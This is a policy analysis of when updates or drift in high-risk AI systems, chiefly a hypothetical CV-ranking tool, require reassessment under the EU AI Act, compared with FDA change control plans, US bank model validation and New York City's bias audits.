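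A middle reading fits the purpose of an assessment better. On this reading, compliance is affected when the evidence from the initial assessment no longer supports the conclusion that the system complies. Correcting a spelling mistake in a menu doesn't weaken the 2028 evidence, but replacing the language model does, because the 2028 tests were run on the old model. This is true whether the error rate rises or falls. No provision states this reading, but it gives the word "affected" a workable meaning.

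Recital 128 supports a fairly wide reading. In the text on the European Commission's *Recital 128* page, a system needs a new assessment whenever a change "may affect" its compliance, such as a change of operating system or software architecture. A new language model in a CV tool seems at least as important as a new operating system. However, a recital only helps courts interpret a law and cannot override an article, and Article 3(23) uses the narrower phrase "is affected".

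The concept of substantial modification comes from older EU product law, which puts more weight on risk than the AI Act does. Schnurr's CERRE paper summarises the test in the Commission's "Blue Guide", a non-binding guide to EU product rules. A modification results in a new product if it alters the original performance, purpose or type in a way the initial risk assessment did not foresee, and if it also changes the nature of the hazard or raises the level of risk. Schnurr says that, as a rule of thumb, such a modification requires new protective measures. By this test, an update that only made a system safer would not be a substantial modification.

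### Changes planned in advance

A provider can avoid a new assessment by planning a change in advance. Article 43(4) expressly allows this for systems that continue to learn after release, meaning that they automatically adapt how they carry out their functions (Recital 128). Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the time of the initial assessment and included them in its technical documentation. Under Annex IV, the documentation must include a detailed description of the planned changes, the technical solutions that will keep the system compliant, and test reports on the changes.

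The CV tool stays fixed between updates, so this exemption does not cover it. Its provider can still rely on the definition, which excludes foreseen and planned changes for every kind of system. Limiting that exclusion to learning systems would leave the words "not foreseen or planned" with no effect for all other systems, and the provisions on documentation and instructions for use mention pre-determined changes without restricting them to systems that learn. One objection is that this reading makes the special rule for learning systems redundant, but the rule more plausibly confirms that a change can count as planned even if nobody decides on it individually.

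The Act does not say how specific a plan must be. A sentence such as "we may update the language model from time to time" foresees the update in the everyday sense. But a conformity assessment has to demonstrate that a system meets the requirements, and nobody can demonstrate anything about a model that does not exist yet. The provider can, however, set limits and describe a test that any new model must pass. For the CV tool, the 2028 plan could have read:

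- We will replace the language model when its vendor withdraws it, using the same vendor's next dated version.
- Before each replacement, we will test the new version on the 2028 test set and on 1,000 recent applications for each type of vacancy named in the instructions.
- The error rate may exceed the 2028 figure by at most one percentage point overall and three points for any group of applicants.
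- If the new version makes any statement in the recruiters' instructions false, the replacement does not count as planned.

A 2029 model would then need a new assessment only if it failed. This matches Schnurr's view that changes to a learning system have to stay within the limits set in the risk assessment. Schnurr also points out that providers can choose a broad initial assessment, which takes more work at the start but leaves less reassessment for them and for customers who adjust the system themselves.

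Deployers learn about the plan from the instructions for use. Article 13(3)(c) requires the instructions to describe any pre-determined changes to the system and its performance. Article 13(3)(e) requires them to give the system's expected lifetime and any necessary maintenance, including its frequency and any software updates. So the employer could have read in 2028 that a new language model would arrive about once a year and might raise the error rate by up to one point.

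Neither provision requires the provider to announce an update when it happens, and neither covers unplanned changes too small to be substantial. The best argument for informing deployers of such changes is Article 13(2), which requires the instructions to be complete and correct. A provider no longer meets that requirement if an update makes the instructions false and it doesn't correct them.

### Notified bodies and self-assessment

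If a notified body has certified a system, that body decides whether a change is substantial and requires a new conformity assessment, or needs only a supplement to the existing certificate (Annex VII, point 4.7, in Osborne Clarke's edition of the Act). The provider must tell the notified body about any intended change that "could affect" the system's compliance or intended purpose, and about any such change it discovers after it has happened.

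The provider of a hiring tool makes this decision itself.

| | Certified by a notified body | Assessed by the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Systems in Annex III | Some biometric systems | All systems under points 2 to 8, such as hiring and credit scoring |
| Changes to report in advance | Any that could affect compliance or purpose | None |
| Who decides whether a change is substantial | The notified body | The provider |
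| Regular outside checks | Periodic audits, with extra tests if the notified body wants them | None |
| Expiry | After four years at most, renewable after a reassessment | None |

The expiry date matters for drift because a certified biometric system has to pass a reassessment at least every four years to keep its certificate, even if its provider has never changed it. The CV tool's provider could leave it unchanged until 2038 without having to repeat the 2028 assessment.

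Certificates under the Act last up to five years for AI in products such as medical devices. The 2026 amendments extended the periodic audits to these systems but did not extend point 4.7 to them, so the law for each product governs how its manufacturer reports changes.

Article 43(6) allows the Commission to bring hiring tools and other self-assessed systems under all or part of the notified-body procedure. The Commission could therefore extend only the duty to report changes, which would cost far less than a full outside assessment of every hiring tool. Before doing so, it must consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity, according to the European Commission's page on the article.

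Until then, the provider's own procedures are the main safeguard. Article 17(1)(a) requires the provider's quality management system to include procedures for managing modifications, and Article 17(1)(d) requires it to specify the tests to run before, during and after development, and how often. The Act does not specify what the modification procedures must contain. The European Parliament's timeline lists one harmonised standard as published, presumably based on prEN 18286, the European draft standard on quality management. Such a standard can help a provider record, test and approve changes consistently, but whether a particular change is substantial still depends on Article 3(23).

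### When someone else makes the change

Under Article 25(1)(b), a deployer that makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system becomes its provider. If an employer's IT department retrained the CV tool on its own hiring records and the change was substantial, the employer would need to assess, document, register and monitor the retrained tool. The company that sold the tool would no longer be the provider of that system.

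The original provider must help the new one. Under the 2026 amendments, this help includes, where relevant, enough technical documentation to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The information about failure modes would be the most useful to recruiters because it shows what to check. But Schnurr finds no direct duty for a company that modifies a system to tell the original provider, and it is unclear whether the original provider has to look out for modifications. An employer could therefore take on a provider's duties without either company noticing, while its recruiters kept relying on instructions written for the old version.

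Article 25(1)(b) also covers any "other third-party" that makes a substantial modification. Read literally, this could include a vendor that changes the language model inside the CV tool without notice. The vendor would then become the provider of a hiring system it might not know exists, which is very unlikely to be the intention. The text does not settle the question, but a better reading is that the vendor changes only its own model, and the CV tool's provider is responsible for the effect on the tool because it chose to build on a model that can change.

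A company can also become a provider without modifying any software. Under Article 25(1)(c), this happens when it gives a system that was not high-risk a new, high-risk purpose. Schnurr's example is a company that licenses a general-purpose chatbot and uses it to build a tool that filters and ranks CVs. It is less clear what happens when HR staff merely use an office assistant to summarise CVs or compare candidates. Nobody has assessed the assistant for hiring, so there is no initial assessment to compare the new use with.

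### Four test cases

The cases below show how much the wording settles.

| Case | What the text settles | What depends on interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| The applicants change and the tool does not | Drift alone requires no new assessment | Whether using the tool for new kinds of jobs modifies its intended purpose |
| The provider retrains the tool after the assessment but before release | This is not a substantial modification, but the version on sale must have undergone an assessment | How much of the assessment the provider must repeat |
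| An update keeps accuracy the same but makes the overseer's guidance false | Human oversight is one of the requirements that count | Whether corrected guidance is enough to avoid a new assessment |
| Six updates each lose half a point of accuracy | The definition refers to the initial assessment, not the previous version | Whether to judge the updates separately or together |

**Drift.** The CV tool's error rate could rise from 8% to 15% without requiring a new assessment, because nobody has changed the system. The provider's monitoring and corrective duties still apply. Article 12 requires logs that help to identify situations that may result in a substantial modification, probably because a learning system can move beyond its planned limits during ordinary use without anyone deciding to change it.

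The employer's move into warehouse hiring does not change the tool's intended purpose, even if it ignores the instructions, because only the provider defines that purpose. The purpose does change if the provider starts to advertise the unchanged tool for warehouse jobs, since sales material counts. Read literally, Article 3(23) would not treat this as a substantial modification, because it requires the new purpose to result from a change to the system. Recital 128 treats a new purpose as enough by itself to call for a new assessment. This is the more sensible result, because the provider has never assessed the tool for warehouse jobs.

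Drift alone does not trigger a new assessment, but retraining the tool to correct it can. A provider that retrains the tool on warehouse CVs changes the system, and may need a new assessment if it did not plan the retraining. The extra work gives providers a reason to leave the tool alone, although Article 20 requires them to act once they have reason to consider it non-compliant. Providers therefore have good reason to plan corrective retraining in the initial assessment.

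**A change between assessment and release.** The definition covers only changes after release, but Article 16(f) requires a high-risk system to undergo a conformity assessment before it reaches the market, and here that system is the retrained one. This rule is stricter than the one for changes after release because it makes no exception for planned or minor changes. At a minimum, the provider should rerun its 1,000 test applications on the version it intends to release and correct the documentation. If a notified body has already issued a certificate, the duty to report changes also applies, since point 4.7 is not limited to changes after release.

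Live tests of new versions are harder to classify. Schnurr explains that sending some users to an updated version could count either as research on that version or as releasing a modified system. The Act exempts research and testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. Article 60 allows such testing for high-risk systems but requires a testing plan, registration, supervision by the authorities and the participants' informed consent. For a CV tool, the participants would presumably include the applicants.

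**False guidance.** Suppose the CV tool's instructions tell recruiters to check applicants with career breaks, and an update cuts that group's share of the tool's errors from 60% to 10% while the overall error rate stays at 8%. If recruiters still catch three out of four errors in that group, the formula given earlier implies that 74 errors per 1,000 applications get through, up from 44. A provider that retested only accuracy would find no change. But the recruiters no longer understand the tool's limitations as Article 14(4)(a) requires, and Article 14 is one of the Section 2 requirements. If the provider left the guidance as it was, compliance would clearly be affected, and an unplanned update would be a substantial modification.

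The answer is less clear if the provider corrects the guidance and retrains the recruiters before releasing the update, because the system then arguably complies throughout. But the provider would have needed a new protective measure, which by Schnurr's rule of thumb points to a substantial modification. His paper also lists modified oversight arrangements among the changes that can alter a system's risks. The case for requiring a new assessment is more convincing, because the 2028 assessment concluded that recruiters could oversee the tool with the old guidance, and nobody has assessed the new guidance.

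Suppose the provider's procedure requires a closer look whenever a new version loses more than one percentage point of accuracy compared with the previous one. Six updates that each lost half a point would all pass, though together they would raise the error rate from 8% to 11%. If the procedure compared each version with the 2028 results instead, the third update would exceed the limit.

The total loss is also much easier to detect than any single step. The formula used earlier for the recruiter, which treats the old error rate as exactly known, gives about 18,600 cases to detect a rise from 8% to 8.5%, and about 560 to detect a rise from 8% to 11%. A fresh sample of 1,000 applications would probably miss each step but detect the total.

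The wording partly supports a cumulative comparison. The definition refers to the initial assessment, and Articles 13 and 15 require the instructions to declare the level of accuracy, so a tool at 89% does not match instructions that declare 92%. But the definition also refers to "a change" in the singular and to its results, so a provider could argue that no single update affected compliance. The counterargument is that even a tiny update affects compliance if it takes the tool below the required level.

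That counterargument fails if the provider declared "at least 88%". All six updates then stay within the declared level, and the provider itself judged in 2028 that 88% was an "appropriate" level of accuracy under Article 15. A notified body would hear of each update that could affect compliance and would reassess the system within four years. With a self-assessed tool, only the provider can add up the accuracy losses.

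### The CERRE hiring variants

In Schnurr's main hiring example, a retailer buys a tool that has passed an assessment for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. It then uses the tool to judge existing employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance data, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. This case is fairly easy to classify because promotion is a separate high-risk use in Annex III, and the developers never trained or validated the model on these kinds of data. Schnurr considers these changes likely to be a substantial modification if the initial assessment did not anticipate them.

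He then describes four milder variants to show where the test becomes ambiguous. The table applies the wording of Article 3(23) to them.

| Variant | Is the system changed? | How the vendor could plan for it | Probable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The retailer uses the tool for all its vacancies | No | Assess the tool for all types of job | Not substantial under Article 3(23), but possibly under Recital 128 |
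| HR retrains the tool on the latest twelve months of applications | Yes | Set a retraining procedure with limits for each group | Substantial if unplanned and if results shift between groups |
| HR adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off in the vendor's settings | Yes | Test a range of settings | Substantial if the new settings are outside the tested range and affect compliance |
| The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model, which significantly affects accuracy | Yes | Set tests that each new model must pass | Substantial unless planned |

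Using the tool for all vacancies keeps it within a single listed use, recruitment. Schnurr finds the law ambiguous on how far a provider or deployer can expand a tool's purpose within one listed use, and asks for guidance. Regardless, a retailer would breach its duty to follow the instructions if it used the tool for jobs they don't name.

Retraining by HR staff does not fit the exemption for learning systems well, because the system does not adapt automatically. The vendor can still plan for the retraining under the general definition. If the vendor did not, and the results shifted between demographic groups, the retailer could become the provider under Article 25. It would then have to assess the system, probably without the expertise to do so.

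A vendor can foresee a change without assessing it. The vendor that made the cut-off adjustable clearly foresaw that customers would change it, but may have tested only the default. In the earlier example, lowering the cut-off nearly doubled the error rate. The simplest remedy is to let customers choose only among settings the vendor has tested, and to state the results for each in the instructions.

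Schnurr leaves open whether replacing a system's underlying model requires a new assessment. The answer depends on whether the initial assessment anticipated the change or the exemption for learning systems applies. The CV tool's 2029 update closely resembles such a replacement. The exemption fits it poorly, because swapping one model for another is not learning. If the 2028 assessment contained no plan for new models, the provider should therefore have carried out a new assessment in 2029, even though the new model made fewer errors than the old one.

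### Tools already in use

The definition also matters for older tools, which the transitional rule in Article 111(2) exempts until their design changes significantly. The European Commission's *Recital 177* page treats "significant change" as equivalent in substance to "substantial modification" and mentions changes of intended purpose as well as design.

The two concepts do not fully match. A provider that never had to carry out a conformity assessment cannot have planned any changes in one, so every later change to an older tool would count as unplanned. A change also cannot affect compliance with requirements that did not yet apply. The comparison would therefore have to concern the risk itself, as in the Blue Guide, and the natural baseline would be the tool as it stood in December 2027. But perhaps nobody measured the tool's accuracy at that point.

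The 2026 amendments do not make clear how much a design can change before the exemption ends. A recital in the text published by the Council of the EU (2026) grants the exemption as long as the design "remains unchanged", but then states that a *significant* change ends it. Article 111(2) also refers to significant changes, so minor ones should not end the exemption.

The exemption may not last long for tools that depend on a rented language model, because the provider has to replace the model when the vendor withdraws it. If a replacement that changes the tool's behaviour counts as a significant change, the provider must comply with all the high-risk rules for the first time. An employer with such a tool could ask the provider now which model it uses and when the vendor plans to withdraw it.

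### How widely to read the definition

Schnurr's argument that a broad reading would deter improvements is based on proportionality. He argues that companies update AI systems frequently as part of building and maintaining them, so routine changes should normally fall outside the definition. He adds that the exemption for learning systems supports this view, and that providers must monitor their systems after release in any case.

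To make it easier to predict which changes require a new assessment, Schnurr proposes that guidance combine general criteria with lists of changes that do and do not count as substantial modifications. The criteria would include new functions that create or increase risks, and significant effects on performance, bias, robustness or interpretability. He recommends drawing on the Commission's draft guidance for the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU law on the security of digital products, because that law's definition of substantial modification has a similar structure. The factors in that guidance include whether a software update opens new routes of attack, enables new attack scenarios or changes the likelihood or impact of known risks.

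The Act's own wording gives some support to a stricter rule. Recital 128 uses "may affect" and Annex VII uses "could affect", which a provider can judge before testing. Whether a change does affect compliance is often clear only after testing. In Xu and Wu's comparison of successive OpenAI models, for example, upgrades that raised the average score still made some answers reliably worse. A provider that has to test an update thoroughly to find out whether it needs a new assessment has already done much of the work of that assessment.

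Green demands evidence that oversight works before an agency adopts an algorithm, which also supports a strict approach. If the same requirement applied to updates, a provider could not assume that recruiters who caught the old version's errors would catch the new version's. Schnurr relies on monitoring, which is weaker here because it depends on outcome data that are scarce in hiring and finds problems only after they have affected applicants.

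The burden of a broad reading would depend on how much work a new assessment involves. According to Schnurr, a manufacturer under the Blue Guide need not repeat tests or produce new documentation for aspects the modification does not affect. If the same applies under the AI Act, a provider that replaced its language model would repeat its accuracy, bias and oversight tests but could reuse its description of the user interface. A broad reading with limited reassessment would answer much of Schnurr's objection, at least for providers that assess their own systems and do not have to wait for a notified body.

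Schnurr suggests that the Commission's AI Office could consider a periodic check on whether a series of minor updates, none substantial alone, adds up to a substantial modification. He warns that this would add to the burden, and he does not propose an interval or a threshold. For the CV tool, the burden could be small. Once a year, the provider could run the current version on the 2028 test set, compare the results with the original ones and check that the instructions are still accurate. Also testing it on recent applications would reveal drift, which a check limited to updates would miss.

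The Commission plans to issue guidelines on the practical application of the rules on substantial modification, according to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, a copy of its list of planned guidance. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) report in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that the draft guidelines of May 2026 covered only which systems are high-risk, with guidance on compliance obligations to follow. In June, Schnurr still described the guidelines on substantial modification as forthcoming.

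The guidance on monitoring plans has a fixed deadline, but according to the recitals of the Digital Omnibus, support measures for the high-risk rules in general need only be in place "in due time". Providers of hiring tools need the guidelines on substantial modification well before December 2027, because a change counts as planned only if it was part of the initial assessment. A provider that learned in 2028 that its plan was too vague would have to assess the tool again to add the missing limits.

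## Change control in medicine, banking and hiring

American regulators in medicine, banking and hiring differ in how they decide when a changed system needs new tests. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a medical device's future changes in advance. Bank supervisors expect banks to keep validating a model for as long as they use it. New York City requires a bias audit of hiring tools every year, whether or not the tool has changed.

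### The FDA's change control plans

The FDA traditionally evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. A manufacturer that wants to make a significant change generally has to send the agency a new submission. This is slow for software that its maker might retrain several times a year. In 2019 the FDA therefore proposed the predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes so that the agency can review them together with the device. Such plans now have a basis in US law. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes what a plan should contain, and the FDA's August 2025 edition keeps the same three parts:

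1. The description of modifications lists each planned change. It states whether software or a person will make the change, whether every hospital will get the same new version and how often updates will come. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test.
2. The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect new data, retrain the model, test the result and release it. It fixes the acceptance criteria beforehand.
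3. The impact assessment compares the device with each change to the device without any, and weighs the benefits and risks. It also covers how the changes affect one another and what they add up to.

If a new version fails the acceptance criteria, the manufacturer does not release it and records the failure. If the version passes and the manufacturer has followed the protocol, no new submission is necessary. Departures from the plan usually require one. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a maker of ventilator software retrains its model for a group of patients named in the plan, but has to determine the correct answers by a different method than the plan specified. The change of method alone requires a new submission.

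A plan also has to keep the device within its intended use. In another example, a manufacturer sells software that looks for misplaced feeding tubes on chest X-rays, and its plan covers better detection and additional X-ray machines. The manufacturer needs a new submission when it retrains the model on the same images to find collapsed lungs as well, even though the new function is just as accurate.

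The AI Act's exception for planned changes works in a similar way, but the FDA reviews the plan, whereas the provider of the CV tool would review its own. The FDA also recommends testing each new version against both the original device and the latest modified version. This would reveal the total of many small losses, a problem the AI Act leaves open.

### A lung-scan tool updated under its plan

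Fibresolve, made by IMVARIA, analyses chest CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. The FDA authorised it in 2024 together with a change control plan. Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 combines the old model with a new one that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath.

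Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, a paper partly from IMVARIA itself, compared the versions on the same 300 patients. Of these, 83 had the disease and 217 had other lung conditions. The update had to meet these limits:

| Requirement | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity significantly above 30% | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) |
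| Specificity significantly above 80% | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) |
| Sensitivity less than 10 points below version 1 | | +3.6 points (interval −1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity less than 10 points below version 1 | | +1.4 points (interval −0.5 to +3.7) |

The 10-point margin applies to the lower end of the interval, so a new version could fail a small test with a wide interval even if it looked as good as the old one. Here the lower end for the change in sensitivity was −1.2 points, well above −10, so version 2 passed.

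With only 83 patients, the 30% floor was a tighter limit than the margin. At the usual 5% level, a version has to find at least 33 of the 83 to be significantly above 30%, so version 2 could have found at most one patient fewer than version 1. In a much larger test, the margin would matter more and would let sensitivity fall from 41% to just above 31%. The new version could then miss about ten more of every 100 patients with the disease without a new submission. The manufacturer derived the margin from the lower end of version 1's confidence interval, which was 31.0% for sensitivity. A smaller original study would have had a wider interval and could have justified a plan that allowed an even larger drop.

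The two versions disagreed about 10 patients. The totals in the table imply that version 2 was right on eight of them and version 1 on two. The update introduced two errors among the 222 cases version 1 had got right, a negative flip rate of 0.9%. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time, so the evidence for an improvement is weak. The paper calls the gain modest.

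The test could not show drift, because its patients came from registries and trials that ran between 2005 and 2018. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that reusing the original cohort is not an independent validation. The FDA recommends that manufacturers explain in the protocol how newer data will supplement or replace older data so that the results reflect current patients, and, if they reuse a test set, how they will avoid tuning the model to it.

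No doctors took part in the comparison either. A doctor who uses Fibresolve after the update may be using two versions, because the software falls back on version 1 when the lung capacity measurement is missing, as it was for 29 of the 300 patients. Both versions detected only 11.8% of cases among patients with near-normal lung capacity, so a doctor who had learned not to rely on a negative result in that group would still be right.

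### What users learn about a new version

The FDA recommends telling users in the labelling that the device has a change control plan and that updates may alter its performance, inputs or use. After an update, the labelling should describe the change, the data behind it and the device's current performance. It should not describe planned changes that the user's version does not yet include, because that could mislead users.

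An appendix lists further questions for manufacturers. How will users see the version when looking at an output? Can they read the new labelling before the update, or decline the update? Will the manufacturer rerun past patients' data on the new model and tell them if the result differs? Recruiters using the CV tool would also benefit from good answers to these questions, but the questions are only suggestions and the guidance as a whole is not binding.

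The FDA treats users' performance in much the same way. It says manufacturers should update user training if appropriate, and an appendix to the guidance suggests they consider whether users need to interact with the device during testing. No manufacturer in the guidance's six example scenarios retests doctors or nurses after an update. The agency largely assumes that trained professionals will adjust if they receive accurate information.

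The original tests may not have included users either. In November 2025 the FDA cleared a2z-Unified-Triage and its change control plan. The software flags seven urgent conditions on abdominal scans. According to Innolitics' *K252366*, a copy of the device's FDA record, the manufacturer tested the software on its own on 675 cases. The acceptance limits were an AUROC above 0.95 for five conditions, and sensitivity and specificity above 80% for the other two. The clinicians the software notifies remain responsible for viewing the full images. That protects patients only if clinicians read an unflagged scan as carefully as they did before they had the tool.

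In 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on devices built on generative AI. According to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), the FDA paper suggests that manufacturers could rerun benchmarks on modified devices, and asks how to evaluate an AI agent that supervises another system. This would extend repeated testing to a supervisor, though an AI rather than a human one.

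### How many devices have plans, and what recalls reveal

Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, found plans for only 43 (5.4%) of 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that the researchers think unidentified barriers remain, because manufacturers with little experience had also obtained plans.

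Other counts are higher, but by any of these counts most AI devices have no plan. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of 168 devices from 2024. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found 22 plans from 2025. Together these exceed the 43 for all three years, so the studies probably identified plans differently. The radiology review also found that the FDA's database and the device's own public summary disagreed for 9 of 34 devices.

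Public information about the plans is incomplete:

| Element of the plan | Share of the 43 devices that disclosed it |
|---|---|
| List of modifications | 90% |
| Modification protocol | 83% |
| How the manufacturer will notify users | 74% |
| Impact assessment | 72% |

Among the devices with a notification plan, 70% relied on changes to the labelling or instructions, and 33% notified users in the software's interface. So only about ten devices in three years had a plan to show doctors a notice of an update on the screen where they read the result.

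The radiology review scored disclosure from 0 to 8 and found an average of 5. None of the public summaries included continuous performance monitoring or a level of drift that would trigger retraining. Manufacturers may have given the FDA such details in confidence, but a hospital cannot tell from the summaries how far a device's performance may fall before its manufacturer acts.

Recalls provide some evidence about device safety, but little about the plans. A study of 950 AI devices linked 60 of them to 182 recall events, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation (AHA's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*). The most common causes were diagnostic or measurement errors. Such early recalls suggest weak testing before release more than a gradual decline in performance.

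*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser and Caiani, 2026) covers 903 devices. Those without information on supporting clinical studies were more likely to be recalled. Incorrect use was associated with a recall rate more than three times as high, but the plausible range was 0.97 to 10.71 times, so the data are also compatible with no effect. If the association is real, it supports testing users as well as software.

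Both datasets end in 2024, before the FDA had authorised most of the radiology plans, so they cannot show whether plans make updates safer. Recalls would also be a poor measure of drift. According to *AEGIS*, a paper on monitoring medical AI after release, a gradual loss of accuracy is not a reportable event, so the FDA's adverse event database cannot capture it.

### Software changes under EU device law

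The EU's Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), which brings together national authorities, has issued guidance on significant changes to devices (MDCG 2020-3). According to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, the guidance covers only "legacy" devices, which still have certificates under the EU's older device rules. Manufacturers of other devices manage changes through their quality systems under the supervision of a notified body. EU device law has no direct equivalent of the AI Act's concept of substantial modification.

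In June 2025 the Medical Device Coordination Group published guidance on how device law and the AI Act fit together (European Commission, *MDCG 2025-6*, 2025). A manufacturer has to apply two separate tests to a change, because a substantial modification under the AI Act is not automatically a significant change under device law, and vice versa (OpenRegulatory, *MDCG 2025-6*). The law firm Bird & Bird expects the two to be hard to align.

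Changes that the manufacturer planned and had assessed at the start are not substantial modifications, and authorities should not treat them as changes to the certified device either, according to RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals. RAPS describes this rule as covering high-risk AI devices generally, while OpenRegulatory mentions only systems that continue to learn. The broader version would support applying the rule to planned updates of a system that stays fixed between releases.

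*The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* says that unplanned updates are so expensive that many manufacturers sell a static model instead. Nobody then corrects the device as hospitals and patient populations change. The reform would add change control plans to EU device law itself, but according to the paper, they would cover only changes a manufacturer can foresee.

The AI Act could make EU rules stricter than the FDA's on how device updates affect users, because an unplanned update that leaves doctors with false guidance could count as a substantial modification.

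### Continuing validation in US banks

Banks use models to decide who gets a loan, to price products and to estimate possible losses. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on the risks of relying on these models. The guidance, which the Federal Reserve called SR 11-7, was the standard for US banks for fifteen years.

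Under SR 11-7, banks were expected to have their models validated by people who had not built them, and who had enough knowledge to find faults and enough standing to get them fixed. Validation meant examining a model's design, monitoring it in use and comparing its predictions with what happened. Banks were also expected to keep an inventory of their models, document changes, validate material changes, and review each model at least once a year to decide whether the existing validation was still sufficient.

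Unlike a change control plan, this approach compares predictions with outcomes. Suppose a credit model predicts that 3% of 2,000 borrowers will default within a year, which is 60 people. If the model is right and defaults are independent, the number will fall between 45 and 75 about 95% of the time. If 84 borrowers defaulted, the bank would have to ask whether the model, the borrowers or the economy had changed. The check can detect drift even if nobody has updated the model. But the bank has to wait a year for the result, and it never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

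SR 11-7 also called for banks to record why staff ignored or reversed a model's output and to track the results. Suppose loan officers approve 100 applicants whom the model rated too risky, with a predicted default rate of 20%. If only 8 default, the officers judged the risk better than the model did, but if 30 default, their overrides made the lending decisions worse.

Comparing these results before and after an update would show whether officers' judgement about the old version still works on the new one. Of the three schemes, this one comes closest to retesting the human, although its main purpose is to find faults in the model. A major limitation is that it misses cases where an officer wrongly accepts the model's output, because there is no override to analyse.

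The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) issued the same guidance. The Federal Reserve expects it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. In a statement quoted in RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026), the FDIC said banks should now tailor their model risk management to their size, complexity and risk.

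Validation, monitoring and governance remain central to US bank regulators' guidance on model risk, according to FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models*. Under the guidance, banks should generally validate a model before first use, but may make exceptions for urgent business needs if they add other controls. They should also validate and monitor models they buy from vendors, and document any customisation. The OCC had already clarified that its guidance does not require small community banks to validate models every year.

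Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* notes that the new guidance covers conventional AI models but excludes generative and agentic ones. Regulators excluded them because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", according to the OCC bulletin quoted in American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. Banks should still draw on their existing governance to control such tools. But rapid change is a reason to test more often, and the most developed rules would not cover a screening tool that a bank built on a rented language model.

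Outsiders cannot easily judge whether continuing validation prevents harm, because bank supervisors keep their examination findings confidential. But over fifteen years of use, large organisations have shown that they can keep model inventories and employ independent validators. Banks have an advantage over employers because they usually learn within a few years whether the model was right about a loan.

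### New York City's annual bias audit

Local Law 144 applies to employers and employment agencies that use automated tools to evaluate candidates in New York City. According to N'dure's *NYC Local Law 144*, they must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and give candidates at least 10 business days' notice. The city has enforced the law since July 2023.

For a tool that scores applicants, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median, then divides it by the share for the highest-scoring group to get the impact ratio. The groups are defined by sex, race and ethnicity, so an audit may not show that a tool ranks older or disabled applicants lower. The law sets no minimum ratio.

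The audit also depends on a date, not a version of the tool. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to an employer each month. The provider replaces the tool's language model at the start of November 2028, and in January 2029 an auditor examines the 2028 applications.

| Applications | Men above the median | Women above the median | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to October 2028, old model | 52% | 48% | 0.92 |
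| November and December 2028, new model | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0.60 |
| All of 2028, as in the audit | 53.75% | 46.25% | 0.86 |

The audited ratio is 0.86, above the four-fifths (0.80) benchmark that many American employers use, while the ratio for the tool in use is 0.60. An auditor who separated the results by version would find this gap, but the law does not require auditors to do so. The employer can rely on the audit until January 2030, fourteen months after the update. If the provider had instead replaced the model the day after the audit, the published result would contain no data on the new model.

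The *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* by the research institute Data & Society describes the law's aim as making employers account for how their systems behave toward the *actual* population of job seekers. In this example, the oldest data are two years old by the end of an audit's year, and the employer may have added warehouse jobs by then.

Even a perfectly timed audit would miss errors that affect all groups equally. If the CV tool's error rate rose from 8% to 13% for both men and women, the impact ratio could stay the same.

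The audit does not test the recruiter either. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies solely on its output, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that believes its recruiters exercise real judgement can therefore conclude that it needs no audit, and nobody has to check whether that belief is correct, before or after an update. The Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act make no such exception for CV-ranking tools.

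This discretion makes compliance hard to measure. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and others sent student investigators to check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers could not tell whether the rest had broken the law, used no such tool or decided that the law did not cover theirs.

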